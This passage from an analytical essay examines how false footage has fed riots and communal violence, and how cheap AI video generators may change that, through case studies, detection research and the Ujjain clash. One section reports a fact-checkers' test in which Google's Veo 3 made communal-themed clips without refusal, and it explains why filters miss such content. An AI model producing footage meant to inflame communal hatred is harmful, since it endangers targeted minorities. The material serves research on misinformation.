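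Even the story behind the first killing was doubtful. Many people believed that the Muslim man had harassed the cousins' relative, but according to a comment article in New Age Islam, the family's own complaint to the police made no such allegation. Exposing the clip as footage from Pakistan would have corrected only part of what viewers believed, and they would still have known that a crowd in Kawal had killed two young men.

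### Alleged insults to the Quran

On the evening of 29 September 2012, people in Ramu, a town in south-eastern Bangladesh, began sharing a Facebook image of a desecrated Quran and falsely blaming a young Buddhist man whose profile appeared to be linked to it. Within hours, crowds were marching through the town. Overnight they destroyed about a dozen Buddhist temples and monasteries and dozens of homes, and the attacks spread to nearby areas the next day. Nobody is known to have died.

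The Daily Star, a Dhaka newspaper, investigated and concluded that someone had fabricated the screenshot linking the young man to the image. Witnesses saw local politicians from rival parties at the rallies before the attacks, some attackers arrived by truck, and the police did little to stop them. If that account is right, the accusation drew the crowd, but people with vehicles and fuel had prepared to use it.

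On the morning of 13 October 2021, during the Hindu festival of Durga Puja, passers-by in Comilla, a city in eastern Bangladesh, saw a copy of the Quran on the knee of a statue in a Hindu shrine. A man streamed the scene live on Facebook, and crowds attacked the shrine within hours. Violence had spread to other districts by evening, and at least seven people died over the following days, including several rioters whom the police shot. Security camera footage then led the police to a Muslim man, whom they accused of taking the book from a mosque and placing it in the shrine.

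The livestream was genuine, so no test for altered video would have caught the false assumption that Hindus had put the Quran there. The camera footage that contradicted that assumption reached the public only after the worst of the attacks.

### A photograph in Manipur and a name in Southport

Soon after clashes between the Meitei and Kuki communities broke out in Manipur, in north-eastern India, on 3 May 2023, a photograph of a young woman's body wrapped in plastic spread with the claim that Kuki men had raped and killed a Meitei woman. The picture showed a woman who had died in Delhi the previous November. On 4 May a Meitei mob killed two men from a Kuki village and sexually assaulted women from the same group. Survivors said that police officers had been present and had left them with the mob.

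Press reports linked the assault to the photograph, and the timing fits. But the photograph can't have started the wider conflict, which began before the photograph spread and went on to kill more than 200 people. The causes of that conflict included disputes over land and over which communities qualified for protected tribal status. At most, the photograph may explain why some men that day thought of sexual violence as revenge.

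On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. That afternoon social media users began circulating an invented Arabic-sounding name for the attacker and a claim that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The police said that evening that the suspect came from Cardiff, but the next night a crowd attacked police outside Southport's mosque and injured more than 50 officers.

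On 1 August a judge allowed the media to publish the suspect's real name, but riots continued elsewhere in England for several days, and on 4 August a crowd tried to set fire to a hotel housing asylum seekers. Nobody died in the disorder. The police inspectorate for England and Wales later found no conclusive evidence that any particular group had planned and coordinated it. The murders alone might have brought out an angry crowd, but the invented identity gave people a reason to go to a mosque. By the time it was disproved, many rioters had a broader grievance about immigration that didn't depend on it.

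### Pictures of a shrine in 1929

A much older case began in Jerusalem in September 1928, when a quarrel broke out over a screen that Jewish worshippers had put up at the Western Wall. The Wall, where Jews pray, forms part of the boundary of the compound that contains the al-Aqsa mosque and the Dome of the Rock. Over the following year Muslim leaders warned that Jews intended to seize the compound, and they offered as evidence pictures of the Dome of the Rock under Jewish symbols. Some were genuine Jewish prints, made as devotional or fund-raising art, so the dispute was about what the pictures meant. Jewish leaders denied any plan to take the mosques.

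Jewish demonstrators marched to the Western Wall on 15 August 1929, and Muslims held a counter-demonstration the next day. Arab crowds began attacking Jews in Jerusalem on 23 August. Rumours that Jews were killing Arabs in the city reached Hebron, about thirty kilometres away, where attackers killed more than 60 Jews on 24 August. Hebron had only one British police officer and a small local force. Across Palestine, 133 Jews and 116 Arabs died within a week, and British forces killed most of the Arabs.

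A British government commission under Walter Shaw investigated and concluded in its 1930 report that Arabs had attacked Jews and that no earlier murders by Jews excused the attack. It attributed the underlying hostility to Arabs' disappointed political hopes and fear for their economic future. The immediate causes it listed included the long dispute over the Wall, provocative newspaper articles on both sides, propaganda aimed at less educated Arabs, and too few troops and reliable police. The commission did not find that Arab leaders had planned the outbreak. One member, Henry Snell, dissented and placed much more blame on the Mufti of Jerusalem, Amin al-Husseini, who had led the campaign over the Wall.

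The historian Yehoshua Porath later described that campaign as a way of drawing ordinary Muslims into nationalist politics. The campaign was therefore deliberate, but it's unclear whether the campaigners wanted a massacre. No one can now tell how many of the attackers in Hebron had seen the pictures rather than heard that Arabs were dying in Jerusalem.

### Measuring the effect of media

Case histories can show that a message came before an attack, but to estimate how much violence it added, researchers need to compare places with different exposure.

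*Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), by David Yanagizawa-Drott, estimates the effect of radio broadcasts on violence in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis, but hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in others nearby. Since the shape of the land between a village and a transmitter is largely a matter of luck, Yanagizawa-Drott could estimate the station's effect by comparing violence in similar villages with different reception. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the total. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, as participation spread from villages with good reception to their neighbours.

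Critics have questioned whether people within range of the signal were listening, because many Rwandans had no radio. Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who killed. The political scientist Scott Straus examined the timing and reach of the broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators for *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He rejected the view that radio was a main cause and found that it mattered only in combination with other pressures. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since an estimate of 10% attributes 90% of the violence to other causes. Neither isolates the effect of a false report, because RTLM broadcast direct encouragement to kill during a genocide that the state was organising.

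The best-known study of social media and violence is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), in which Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz examined 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years. They measured weekly anti-refugee sentiment from posts on the Facebook page of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts, attacks rose more in towns with high Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns with low use. The same news events could have stirred up both the posts and the attackers, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at periods when Facebook or local internet connections failed. The link largely disappeared in those periods.

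Facebook does not publish its number of users by town, so the researchers estimated it, partly from the number of people who followed Nutella's German page. Critics doubted that these followers were representative of Facebook users in general. The outages are the better evidence, though there were few of them. The study supports the idea that online messages can add to violence, but the posts were hostile and not necessarily false, so it does not estimate what one fabricated clip would do.

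### Rumours that ended in nothing

In most of these cases the false message was tied to something real, such as a killing in Kawal, a copy of the Quran in Comilla or three murders in Southport. It usually spread among people who were already afraid or hostile, and it gave them someone nearby to blame. Police were often absent, outnumbered or unwilling to act. These features may not be warning signs, because this section includes only cases where violence followed, with no control cases like Horowitz's for comparison.

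Cases in which false messages spread without causing violence could easily outnumber the known attacks. If the kidnapping warnings reached 10,000 Indian villages, a figure invented for illustration, the 69 attacks IndiaSpend counted would mean that fewer than one village in a hundred turned violent. To learn how those villages differed from the rest, researchers would need to visit some that stayed peaceful, because journalists rarely report from them.

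Near misses are sometimes recorded. Two chases in Karbi Anglong on 7 June ended without a captive. If someone had been caught, there might have been a death a day earlier, and if no strangers had driven in the next evening, the district might not appear in any count. Similar rumours spread across Indonesia in early 2023. In Wamena, a riot followed in which twelve people died, most of them rioters killed by police. In Kupang, market traders took the same kind of story to the regional police chief, who assured them it was only a rumour, and there are no reports of a riot there.

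Counting only riots also misses other kinds of harm, such as threats that drive people out of a city. In 2012, after fighting in Assam, people from India's north-east living in cities elsewhere received threatening text messages. According to Open's *Assam 2012*, 29,000 of them left Bangalore in three days, and perhaps 14 people died in overcrowding and scuffles on the trains home.

The number of deaths per attack varied widely. IndiaSpend recorded one death in 15 attacks in Odisha, but seven deaths in two attacks in Jharkhand. The rumours were much the same in both states, so the difference probably came from what happened after the crowds gathered.

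## What AI changes about false footage

The people who spread India's kidnapping videos had to use existing images, such as a Pakistani safety film and photographs from Syria. In late 2026, a video generator can produce footage of a kidnapping on a particular street, or a fire at a particular shrine, for a few dollars.

### What the generators can do

A video generator turns a written description, sometimes with a picture or a recording to imitate, into a moving clip. By November 2026, sound, an afterthought a year earlier, was standard and clips usually ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), which summarises a ranking of the leading models. At least one of the top three had open weights, which means anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, where the company that built it can't see or refuse their requests.

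On 25 November the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound. It costs 0.5 yuan per second, a tenth of the price of its rival Seedance 2.5, according to 界面's news report *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026). A full-length clip therefore costs 15 yuan, or about two US dollars. At the time, MAGI-2 ranked first in the testing firm Artificial Analysis' rankings. Google had cut its own price by 30% three weeks earlier, as Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. The new price is $0.07 per second at standard quality, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), so a 15-second clip, the longest the model makes, costs just over a dollar. Worse footage costs even less, with one low-ranked model listed at $0.30 per minute in mid-2026 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

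The models have also become better at keeping a scene consistent. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 can cut between several camera shots in one clip and match lip movements to speech in several languages, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Google's model keeps a person's face and clothes the same from different camera angles, and users can change the background or lighting without starting again.

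Voice generators can copy a particular person's voice. Listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time in research by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, cited in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025). A forged message from the border town's cleric would therefore sound real to most listeners, though some might still ask why the cleric had never talked like that before.

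### What old footage can't supply

In November 2026, posts on X claimed that armed members of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation, had attacked a mosque in Ghaziabad, Uttar Pradesh. The video showed men with swords outside a mosque. One caption said that Muslims were trapped inside, several were injured and the local police seemed "compromised", which gave readers a reason to expect no help from the authorities.

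The footage was real but more than four years old. *Is This a Recent Clip of RSS Members Attacking a Mosque* (Anika K, 2026), a fact-check for the Indian news site The Quint, used a reverse image search to find a post from 12 April 2022 with the same pictures. A news report from that day placed the scene in Sarangpur, a town in another state, and the buildings matched street-level images of Sarangpur on Google Maps. The Ghaziabad police replied under the viral post that no such incident had happened in their area. Five days before The Quint's fact-check, the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) had dated the video to 2022, but the clip was still spreading when The Quint checked it.

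All of these checks except the police denial depended on an original video existing. If someone had generated the clip with AI, there would have been no 2022 post, old news report or street in Sarangpur to find. Fact-checkers would have had to fall back on the police, whom the caption had already told people not to trust. They could explain the real clip as Sarangpur in 2022, but they could only have said that a generated scene never happened, leaving viewers with a vivid picture and no explanation for it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reviews research suggesting that corrections work partly by giving people an alternative account.

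Synthetic footage can also include the right local details. A resident of Ghaziabad might notice that the old clip shows a different mosque, whereas a generator can imitate the real one. But the people who know a building best can usually go and look at it. Accurate detail probably does more to persuade people in the next district, or officials in a foreign capital, who have seen the building in photographs but can't go and check it that night.

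Fake footage from several matching angles creates a different problem. People reasonably take a second video of the same event, from another phone, as confirmation. If one person can produce both, the second video confirms nothing. Byman and colleagues advise being suspicious of a single source, but this is harder to do when one forger's videos can appear to come from three witnesses.

AI's advantage in speed is mainly that it can make footage to fit the news. Anyone can recaption an old clip in seconds, but first they have to find a suitable one. After a car explosion killed 15 people in Delhi on 10 November 2025, a video spread through WhatsApp groups in northern India within hours. It appeared to show Muslim men dressed as doctors in a laboratory, plotting to poison Hindu vegetable markets with ricin. Deepfake Watch's *BJP Is Normalising AI Hate*, a newsletter from a project of the fact-checkers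 at BOOM, reports that the laboratory was synthetic. The video's story built on a real case in which police had arrested a doctor over a plot to make ricin. An old clip is unlikely to have matched that case so closely.

### What the safeguards stop

In late 2025 the BOOM team tested whether Google's Veo 3, then one of the most popular video generators, would make footage on communal themes. The team asked for scenes that reflected familiar accusations against Muslims, without explicit calls for violence. Deepfake Watch describes three such requests. Veo 3 produced all three videos in less than a minute each, without a warning or a visible label.

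Three successes don't show how often Google's models refuse such requests, and the models may behave differently now than when they were tested a year ago. The test does suggest why this kind of material is hard to block. A filter can look for gore, a famous face or a call for violence, but a video that spreads a communal lie may contain none of these. The harm depends on which group the people on screen seem to belong to and what viewers already suspect of that group, and both vary by region. A year before that test, BOOM found that Meta's image generator produced hostile pictures of Muslims whose meaning depended on Indian stereotypes.

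When people use Seedance 2.0 in ByteDance's editing app CapCut, the app blocks input pictures that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. This helps protect politicians and cartoon studios, but it doesn't prevent fake footage of a shrine. Google and ByteDance also put invisible watermarks in their AI-generated videos, but someone watching one in a group chat won't see the watermark.

Some of this material is not presented as evidence. In September 2025, according to Deepfake Watch, the BJP's Assam branch published an AI-made video in which Muslims and "illegal immigrants" take over the state after the party loses power. Few viewers can have mistaken it for news, since it was set in the future. Such videos might still deepen the hatred that Horowitz lists as the first condition for a riot, and so make a later fabrication easier to believe.

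### How well people spot fakes

People asked to tell AI-made video from real footage are right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 adults in the United States in November 2025. Each participant watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and they scored 62.5% on average. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video, who averaged 60%.

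That 60% combines very different results. The 87 viewers correctly identified 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those made from text alone, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The still-picture method may not be the reason, because the text-based clips came from Veo 3 and the animated ones from a different generator.

Those clips showed scenery, history and film scenes, or people going about their day. Liang and colleagues ran the test closest to a fabricated flashpoint, asking 20 reviewers to judge clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The reviewers recognised generated footage 60.3% of the time, but only 40.7% of the time when it came from Seedance 2.0. Five reviewers judged each fake, and all five thought 633 of the roughly 16,000 were real. That is only 4%, but it may be the most worrying figure, because a forger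 can discard the failures and post the best one. Automated detectors also struggled with those 633.

Spotting a fake in the border town would be harder than in these tests in some ways and easier in others. The participants knew that some clips were fake and were looking for flaws, and those in the second study could replay a clip as often as they liked. A resident woken by a cousin's message would have no such warning. But the resident would know who sent the clip, what the shrine looks like and perhaps the caretaker's phone number, while the participants had only the clip itself to go on.

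Xue and colleagues also asked participants to estimate their own performance. On average they expected to get 62% right, almost exactly their score, but they placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Those who were more confident in their judgements than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips. This is a correlation, and it is based on what people said they would do. If it holds for real sharing, the people who pass on fabricated footage of a fire will tend to be the ones who sound most certain about it.

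People also mistake real footage for generated footage. Liang's reviewers made this mistake with crisis footage 22.8% of the time, and viewers in the second study recognised real nature footage as real only 48% of the time.

### When real footage passes for fake

Claiming that real evidence is fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend, works best on viewers who already doubt genuine recordings. Mohamed studied how this worked in Sudan by comparing replies on X to a fake recording with replies to a false claim that a real recording was fake. Sudan's army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti.

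The fake appeared in March 2024, when an Israeli news presenter posted audio in which Burhan seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. This distrust is weak evidence of a resilient public, because signs of AI made up only 10.3% of the reasons for it. Suspicion of the presenter made up 37%, and another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording but objected to the caption. One of them defended the order, arguing that the army might as well use the buildings before the other side bombed them. That commenter believed the fake, but the reply's holistic label in the study was still distrust.

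In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two colleagues, but the recording was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% expressed acceptance. Many commenters reasoned that AI couldn't yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument is weaker now that Google's November 2026 model can generate natural dialogue between distinct speakers.

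The same excuse worked far better when people wanted to believe it. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti was dead and that any new video of him was AI-generated or showed a double. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed people about the story. Of the 378 respondents who had since seen a video of him, 47.4% thought it was fake or weren't sure. Mohamed attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. Many Sudanese hoped Hemedti was dead, while hardly anyone had a reason to hope Ardol was innocent.

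The comments can't show how common any of this is, because they are about a hundred popular replies to each post, from people who chose to respond, and Mohamed removed those with profanity. They are better evidence of how people argue than of what Sudanese people believe. Mohamed's warning about them still deserves attention, because if people reject a fake when it clashes with their politics, their scepticism won't protect them from one that agrees with their politics. The clip of the burning shrine is a fake of the second kind, since it goes to a majority that already suspects the minority.

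In another case from Sudan, in March 2024, members of the public made an openly AI-generated recording in which Hemedti appeared to conspire with civilian leaders. Other people and national television then shared it as authentic.

In a flashpoint, the excuse that real footage is fake may do the most damage when people use it against a correction. Suppose the caretaker films the undamaged shrine at midnight. Anyone who wants the crowd to stay angry can reply that this video is the fake one. The caretaker could invite people to come and look, but the video was meant to make that unnecessary. A government can also use the excuse to deny a real massacre, which leaves the survivors with a grievance it won't acknowledge.

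### The argument over supply and demand

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that people already had all the false material they wanted before generative AI. If so, convincing fakes that are easy to make will change little. False stories were already easy to invent, and many false posts went unnoticed. The paper argues that demand limits how much false material people consume, and that this demand comes mainly from a small group of very active users who are strongly partisan or have little trust in institutions. These users want support for a broad narrative, so it hardly matters which clip provides it. People also have limited time to watch videos, however many are made.

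They also doubt that better fakes will make much difference. Forgers have long been able to make convincing pictures with Photoshop, yet fact-checkers still struggle more with real images taken out of context. Generative AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often. By their estimate, AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for the benefit to misinformation to outweigh the benefit to reliable news.

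The Ghaziabad clip supports their side. Somebody wanted footage of a mosque under attack, and a video from 2022 was enough. Two months earlier, in *Does This Video Show a 136-Year-Old Mosque Being Demolished in Kolkata?*, Anika K (2026) had traced another such video to Bangladesh. It showed people vandalising a building, but posts had presented it as the demolition of a Kolkata mosque to make room for a Hindu temple. In Sudan, too, most disinformation was false text or pictures out of context, and Mohamed concludes that the public's readiness to believe was a bigger problem than the number of deepfakes.

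Later research mostly supports the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. Berriche (2024), in *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, a French doctoral thesis, found that only a small group of Twitter users shared false news. They were no less educated than other users, but more politicised and more critical of institutions. Berriche adds that they post so much that they can push their side's opinions into public debate.

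It is less clear how far this applies to riots. An election depends on what millions of people think, so a fake that sways a few hundred usually doesn't change the result, but in some towns a few hundred people are enough to form a mob. National averages are a poor guide to what happens in one neighbourhood on one night, and studies of Twitter and Facebook miss the private groups through which the Indian warnings spread. Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies and that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

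Demand also varies over time. In the hours after the Delhi explosion, people badly wanted to know who was responsible, and officials had released few details. An AI generator can fill a gap like that before any genuine footage exists. The sceptics can point to Muzaffarnagar, where somebody filled the same kind of gap with an old lynching video from Pakistan. But old footage works best when any picture of an outrage will do, so their case is weakest when people want to see one specific event that nobody has filmed.

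### A worked example

Some invented numbers help separate these arguments. Suppose people make 1,000 fakes about communal attacks in a year. Of these, 5% reach a tense town, viewers there believe 20% of those, and 1% of the believed ones reach a group ready to attack. The expected number of incidents is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.1, or one incident every ten years on average. The other rows of the table show what could happen if AI multiplied the number of fakes by ten.

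| Scenario | Fakes made | Reach a tense town | Believed | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Ten times the supply, same rates | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten times the supply, but attention lets only 50 through | 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Only 50 get through, and viewers believe 40% | 10,000 | 50 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 500 get through, but viewers believe only 2% | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.1 |

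If the rates hold, ten times as many fakes produce ten times as many incidents. If attention is the limit, the extra 9,000 fakes don't by themselves add incidents, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. Quality can still matter in that case, because the 50 that get through may be the most convincing of a much larger pile. In the last row, people's increased suspicion offsets the extra fakes, but it would probably also make them doubt the caretaker's video.

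The limit of 50 is also unlikely to stay fixed, because people in a town who ignore such clips in an ordinary week may watch little else on the night after a murder.

The 1% covers everything that Horowitz, Brass and Wilkinson disagree about, including hatred, organisers and the police. Halving it would halve every figure in the last column, whatever happened to the supply. Researchers also know least about this rate, because few studies of misinformation measure what people do afterwards. The detection tests recorded labels, Xue and colleagues recorded intentions to share, and Mohamed counted comments. Berriche observed real sharing, but a person who forwards a clip may have no intention of going out to act on it. To estimate the 1%, researchers would need to know who in a town had seen a fake, who believed it and who then turned up.

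## Unrest in which AI-made footage has played a part

On the morning of 28 September 2026, a crowd in Ujjain, a Hindu pilgrimage city in central India, threw stones at police guarding the partial demolition of a mosque. The police used tear gas and batons. They later said that AI-made images and videos had helped draw the crowd. Nobody outside the police has confirmed that, and the demolition itself gave people in Ujjain a reason to be angry.

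### Three days in Ujjain

The dispute began over the widening of a road near the main temple in Ujjain, which will host the Simhastha, a festival that attracts tens of millions of Hindu pilgrims, in 2028. Part of the Shahi Masjid, a mosque at least a century old, was in the road's path. Reports put the length of that part at anywhere from 9 to 11 feet. On 9 September the Madhya Pradesh High Court dismissed two petitions against its removal. According to The New Indian Express' *MP High Court allows partial demolition of Shahi Masjid in Ujjain* (2026), the judge thought the petitioners were raising one dispute after another to get special treatment for a religious building. Geo News' *Mosque demolition protests in India's Ujjain turn violent* (2026) notes that the road scheme also affected a Hindu temple and part of the chief minister's ancestral home.

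Protests started on Saturday 26 September. By Sunday night, earthmovers stood near the mosque and a large crowd had gathered. Before dawn, the mosque committee and Muslim religious leaders agreed to take down the affected part themselves, and the protesters went home, according to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026). The committee then began taking it down with hammers at its own expense. The city's qazi, a senior Muslim cleric, released a video accepting the road widening and asking people to stay indoors, the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026) reported.

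The agreement failed to keep people at home. A few hours later, women blocked a road about five kilometres away, and young men threw stones from the narrow lanes around the mosque. *Fresh stone pelting in Ujjain over Shahi Masjid portion demolition* (IANS, 2026) reports a second round of stone-throwing later that morning. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026) reports that six police officers were hurt, and none of the reports mentions a death. The crowd fought the police, so this was not communal violence, but it could easily have become so in a city with about 2,500 officers on the streets and a Hindu temple on the same road.

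The order of events matters for judging the police's claim. The right-hand column below lists the posts that the police described to Nai Dunia.

| Time | At the mosque | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 27 September | Earthmovers arrive and a crowd gathers | An Instagram post asks people to come to the square beside the mosque |
| Monday, about 2 am | The crowd stays while leaders negotiate | A video calls as many people as possible to the mosque |
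| 4 to 5 am | The two sides agree and the crowd leaves | |
| About 8 am | News spreads that the work is starting, and people return | That morning a man films himself saying that the police have brought an earthmover and everyone should hurry to the mosque |
| About 9.30 am | Stones, then tear gas | |
| Time not published | | The alleged AI-made images and videos |

### The police's claim

The police told Nai Dunia that fabricated videos made with AI had appeared on two men's social media accounts, and that other posts compared the Shahi Masjid with the mosque in Ayodhya that Hindu militants destroyed in 1992. Another Hindi newspaper, Jagran (2026), reported that the police accused the people behind the posts of falsely claiming that the authorities would raze the whole mosque. Nai Dunia reported that by 1 October the police had arrested 24 of the 34 people accused and got more than a hundred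 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked. They were still trying to find out who had made the inflammatory material.

The claim that AI contributed to the clash grew stronger as it spread. On Monday the district's top official blamed rumours of a forced demolition, and Geo News's account of those remarks does not mention AI. On Tuesday afternoon Jagran reported that AI-made images had played a role, but added that police were still investigating how much the messages and videos had contributed. By then a news site article, *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes* (Kumar, 2026), had already described a fake AI video as the reason for the entire clash. The article appeared less than 24 hours after the first stones were thrown and is one of the few to describe the material, which it says showed the whole building coming down.

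No independent fact-checker appears to have published an analysis of the clips, and no court has yet ruled on them. Organiser's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid demolition Fact Check* (2026) came out on Monday at 10.40 am, about an hour after the stone-throwing began, and correctly stated in its headline that only part of the mosque would be demolished. Organiser is close to the Hindu nationalist RSS, so few of the protesters were likely to trust it. The fact that the city planned only a partial demolition also does not show that anyone used AI to suggest otherwise.

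### What else could have drawn the crowd

People in Ujjain had several reasons to go to the mosque that did not depend on synthetic footage. Most obviously, workers were knocking down part of it. The imam had warned that this could endanger the rest of the building, and by 1 October Nai Dunia had reported in a headline that a minaret had fallen and the roof had been damaged during the work. That doesn't make a video of total destruction true, but it makes the people who feared more damage than the city had promised look less gullible.

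In January 2025 the authorities had demolished another Ujjain mosque, the Takiya Masjid, to make room for visitors to the main temple. Someone who remembered that could easily have believed a message saying the Shahi Masjid was next.

The posts that the police described in most detail were ordinary videos of people talking. The man who said an earthmover had arrived needed only a phone, and his news may have been out of date. The New Indian Express reported that the machines had left after the agreement, while Nai Dunia reported only that they had stood there on Sunday night. Either way, he told people where to go and how urgent it was, which a synthetic clip of a falling minaret might not have conveyed.

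Real footage of mosques under attack was also easy to find. Five days before the clash, Anika K had found that a video said to show the demolition of a Kolkata mosque came from Bangladesh. Anyone who wanted to frighten people in Ujjain could have used that clip with a new caption.

A correction would not have satisfied everyone either. The state president of AIMIM, a mainly Muslim political party, alleged in a video that some people had traded away the mosque to protect their business interests. A follower who agreed would have known that the committee had consented, and would have been angry for that reason.

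The best argument for the police's claim is the timing. The crowd had gone home at about five, but by half past nine people were throwing stones. Something changed their minds, or brought out different people. A convincing video of the whole mosque collapsing could have done so, because it would have made the agreement look like a trick. But the sight or sound of hammers at eight o'clock could have had the same effect. The police also said that some of the young men came from outside the city, and those men may never have accepted the agreement.

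### Who gains from blaming AI

Officials had an interest in blaming fake videos for the trouble, because this drew attention away from their decision to demolish part of a mosque in a tense city and from the failure of 2,500 officers to prevent a riot that had been building for two days. Nai Dunia asked in its headline whether the clash was an intelligence failure or a planned provocation. On Tuesday the police kept journalists out of the area after 10 am, which made the official account harder to check.

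In January 2026, police in the Hindu pilgrimage city of Varanasi opened cases against people who had shared allegedly AI-made images of demolition at Manikarnika Ghat, a riverside cremation ground. The fact-checking site BOOM found that the viral images mixed fact and fiction, but that a shrine had been demolished. Anyone who accepted the official claim that the images were fake would have been wrong about the shrine.

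Indian authorities don't pursue all AI-made material with equal energy. *Cheap, Fast, Cinematic*, an investigation for BOOM (Chowdhury, 2025), followed a complaint about the video that the BJP's Assam branch had published three months earlier. Petitioners argued that it broke sections 196 and 299 of the criminal code, which cover promoting enmity between groups and outraging religious feelings. A case registered with the police had made almost no progress by 20 December. In Ujjain, where the BJP also runs the state government, the police used the same two sections against the accused influencers within about a day.

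The police may be right that the clips exist. Synthetic videos of a mosque demolition would have been easy to make, and one of the accused may well have made some. The police could prove that the clips exist by releasing the files, but they would still have to show that people in the crowd had watched them.

### How to grade a case

To show that AI footage played a part in unrest, one has to show that the item was AI-made, that people who took part had seen or heard it beforehand, and that it changed what they did. None of the three has been proven in the Ujjain case.

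Public databases usually don't establish whether a fake caused the unrest that followed it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates AI incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Attributes Statements to Indian Home Minister* (2025) classed a fake clip of the minister, Amit Shah, as a hazard because it had caused no harm. This is a sensible way to file reports, but a riot that follows a fake could still have happened without it.

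If a clip raises the risk of violence by the same number of percentage points in two towns, it is more likely to be the reason for a riot in the calmer one. Suppose one town already had a 60% chance of violence, and a clip raised it to 80%. If violence then breaks out, the chance that it would not have happened without the clip is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. In a calmer town where the clip raised the risk from 5% to 25%, that chance is (25 − 5) ÷ 25, or 80%. The formula assumes that the clip never prevents violence that would otherwise have occurred.

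Ujjain, after two days of protest, was much more like the first town. So were Jakarta in August 2025 and London in November 2023.

### A looted house in Indonesia

A video that spread in mid-August 2025 appeared to show Sri Mulyani Indrawati, then Indonesia's finance minister, calling teachers a burden on the state. She had not said this. On 19 August she described the clip as a deepfake combined with an incomplete excerpt from a speech she gave on 7 August. In that speech she had asked whether the state budget should cover all of teachers' pay or whether the public should contribute. The fake was awkward to deny because her real words were close enough to it to annoy many of the same people.

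Protests over generous housing allowances for members of parliament began in Jakarta on 25 August. Three days later a police armoured vehicle ran over and killed a young motorcycle-taxi driver, and the protests turned into riots in many cities. In the early hours of 31 August, looters broke into Sri Mulyani's house on the outskirts of Jakarta and carried off her belongings.

The fake video can't explain the riots, because the allowances and the driver's death were real and far bigger grievances. It might explain why looters chose Sri Mulyani's house, since it had given millions of people a personal reason to resent her. But crowds also looted the homes of several members of parliament that weekend, including that of Ahmad Sahroni, who had really called people who wanted to dissolve parliament the stupidest in the world. Sri Mulyani was also the public face of the government's taxes and spending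 cuts, so she could have been a target without the video.

Interviews with the looters might distinguish between these reasons. Someone who came to take a television would probably give a different answer from a teacher's son who had watched the clip, although both might use the clip as an excuse.

### Fake audio before a march in London

The recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, is older and cruder, but its timing was almost ideal for causing trouble. It circulated in the days before Armistice Day, 11 November 2023, when Britain would remember its war dead and a large pro-Palestinian march was planned. In the audio, a voice like Khan's dismissed the remembrance events with an obscenity, said the march should take priority and boasted of controlling the police.

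Far-right accounts shared the recording. On the day, counter-protesters fought with police near the Cenotaph, the national war memorial. The police arrested more than a hundred people, most of them counter-protesters. Khan later told the BBC that the recording had almost led to serious disorder. The police decided that the recording was not a criminal offence.

Some of the counter-protesters had probably heard the audio, but it is doubtful that it brought many of them out, because well-known far-right figures had already urged people to come and defend the Cenotaph. In a newspaper article that week, the home secretary had also accused the police of favouring pro-Palestinian protesters, so the fake repeated a claim its audience had just heard from a cabinet minister. Showing that the audio mattered would require finding people who decided to travel to London after hearing it, and no published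 research has done that.

### Footage that did not pretend to be real

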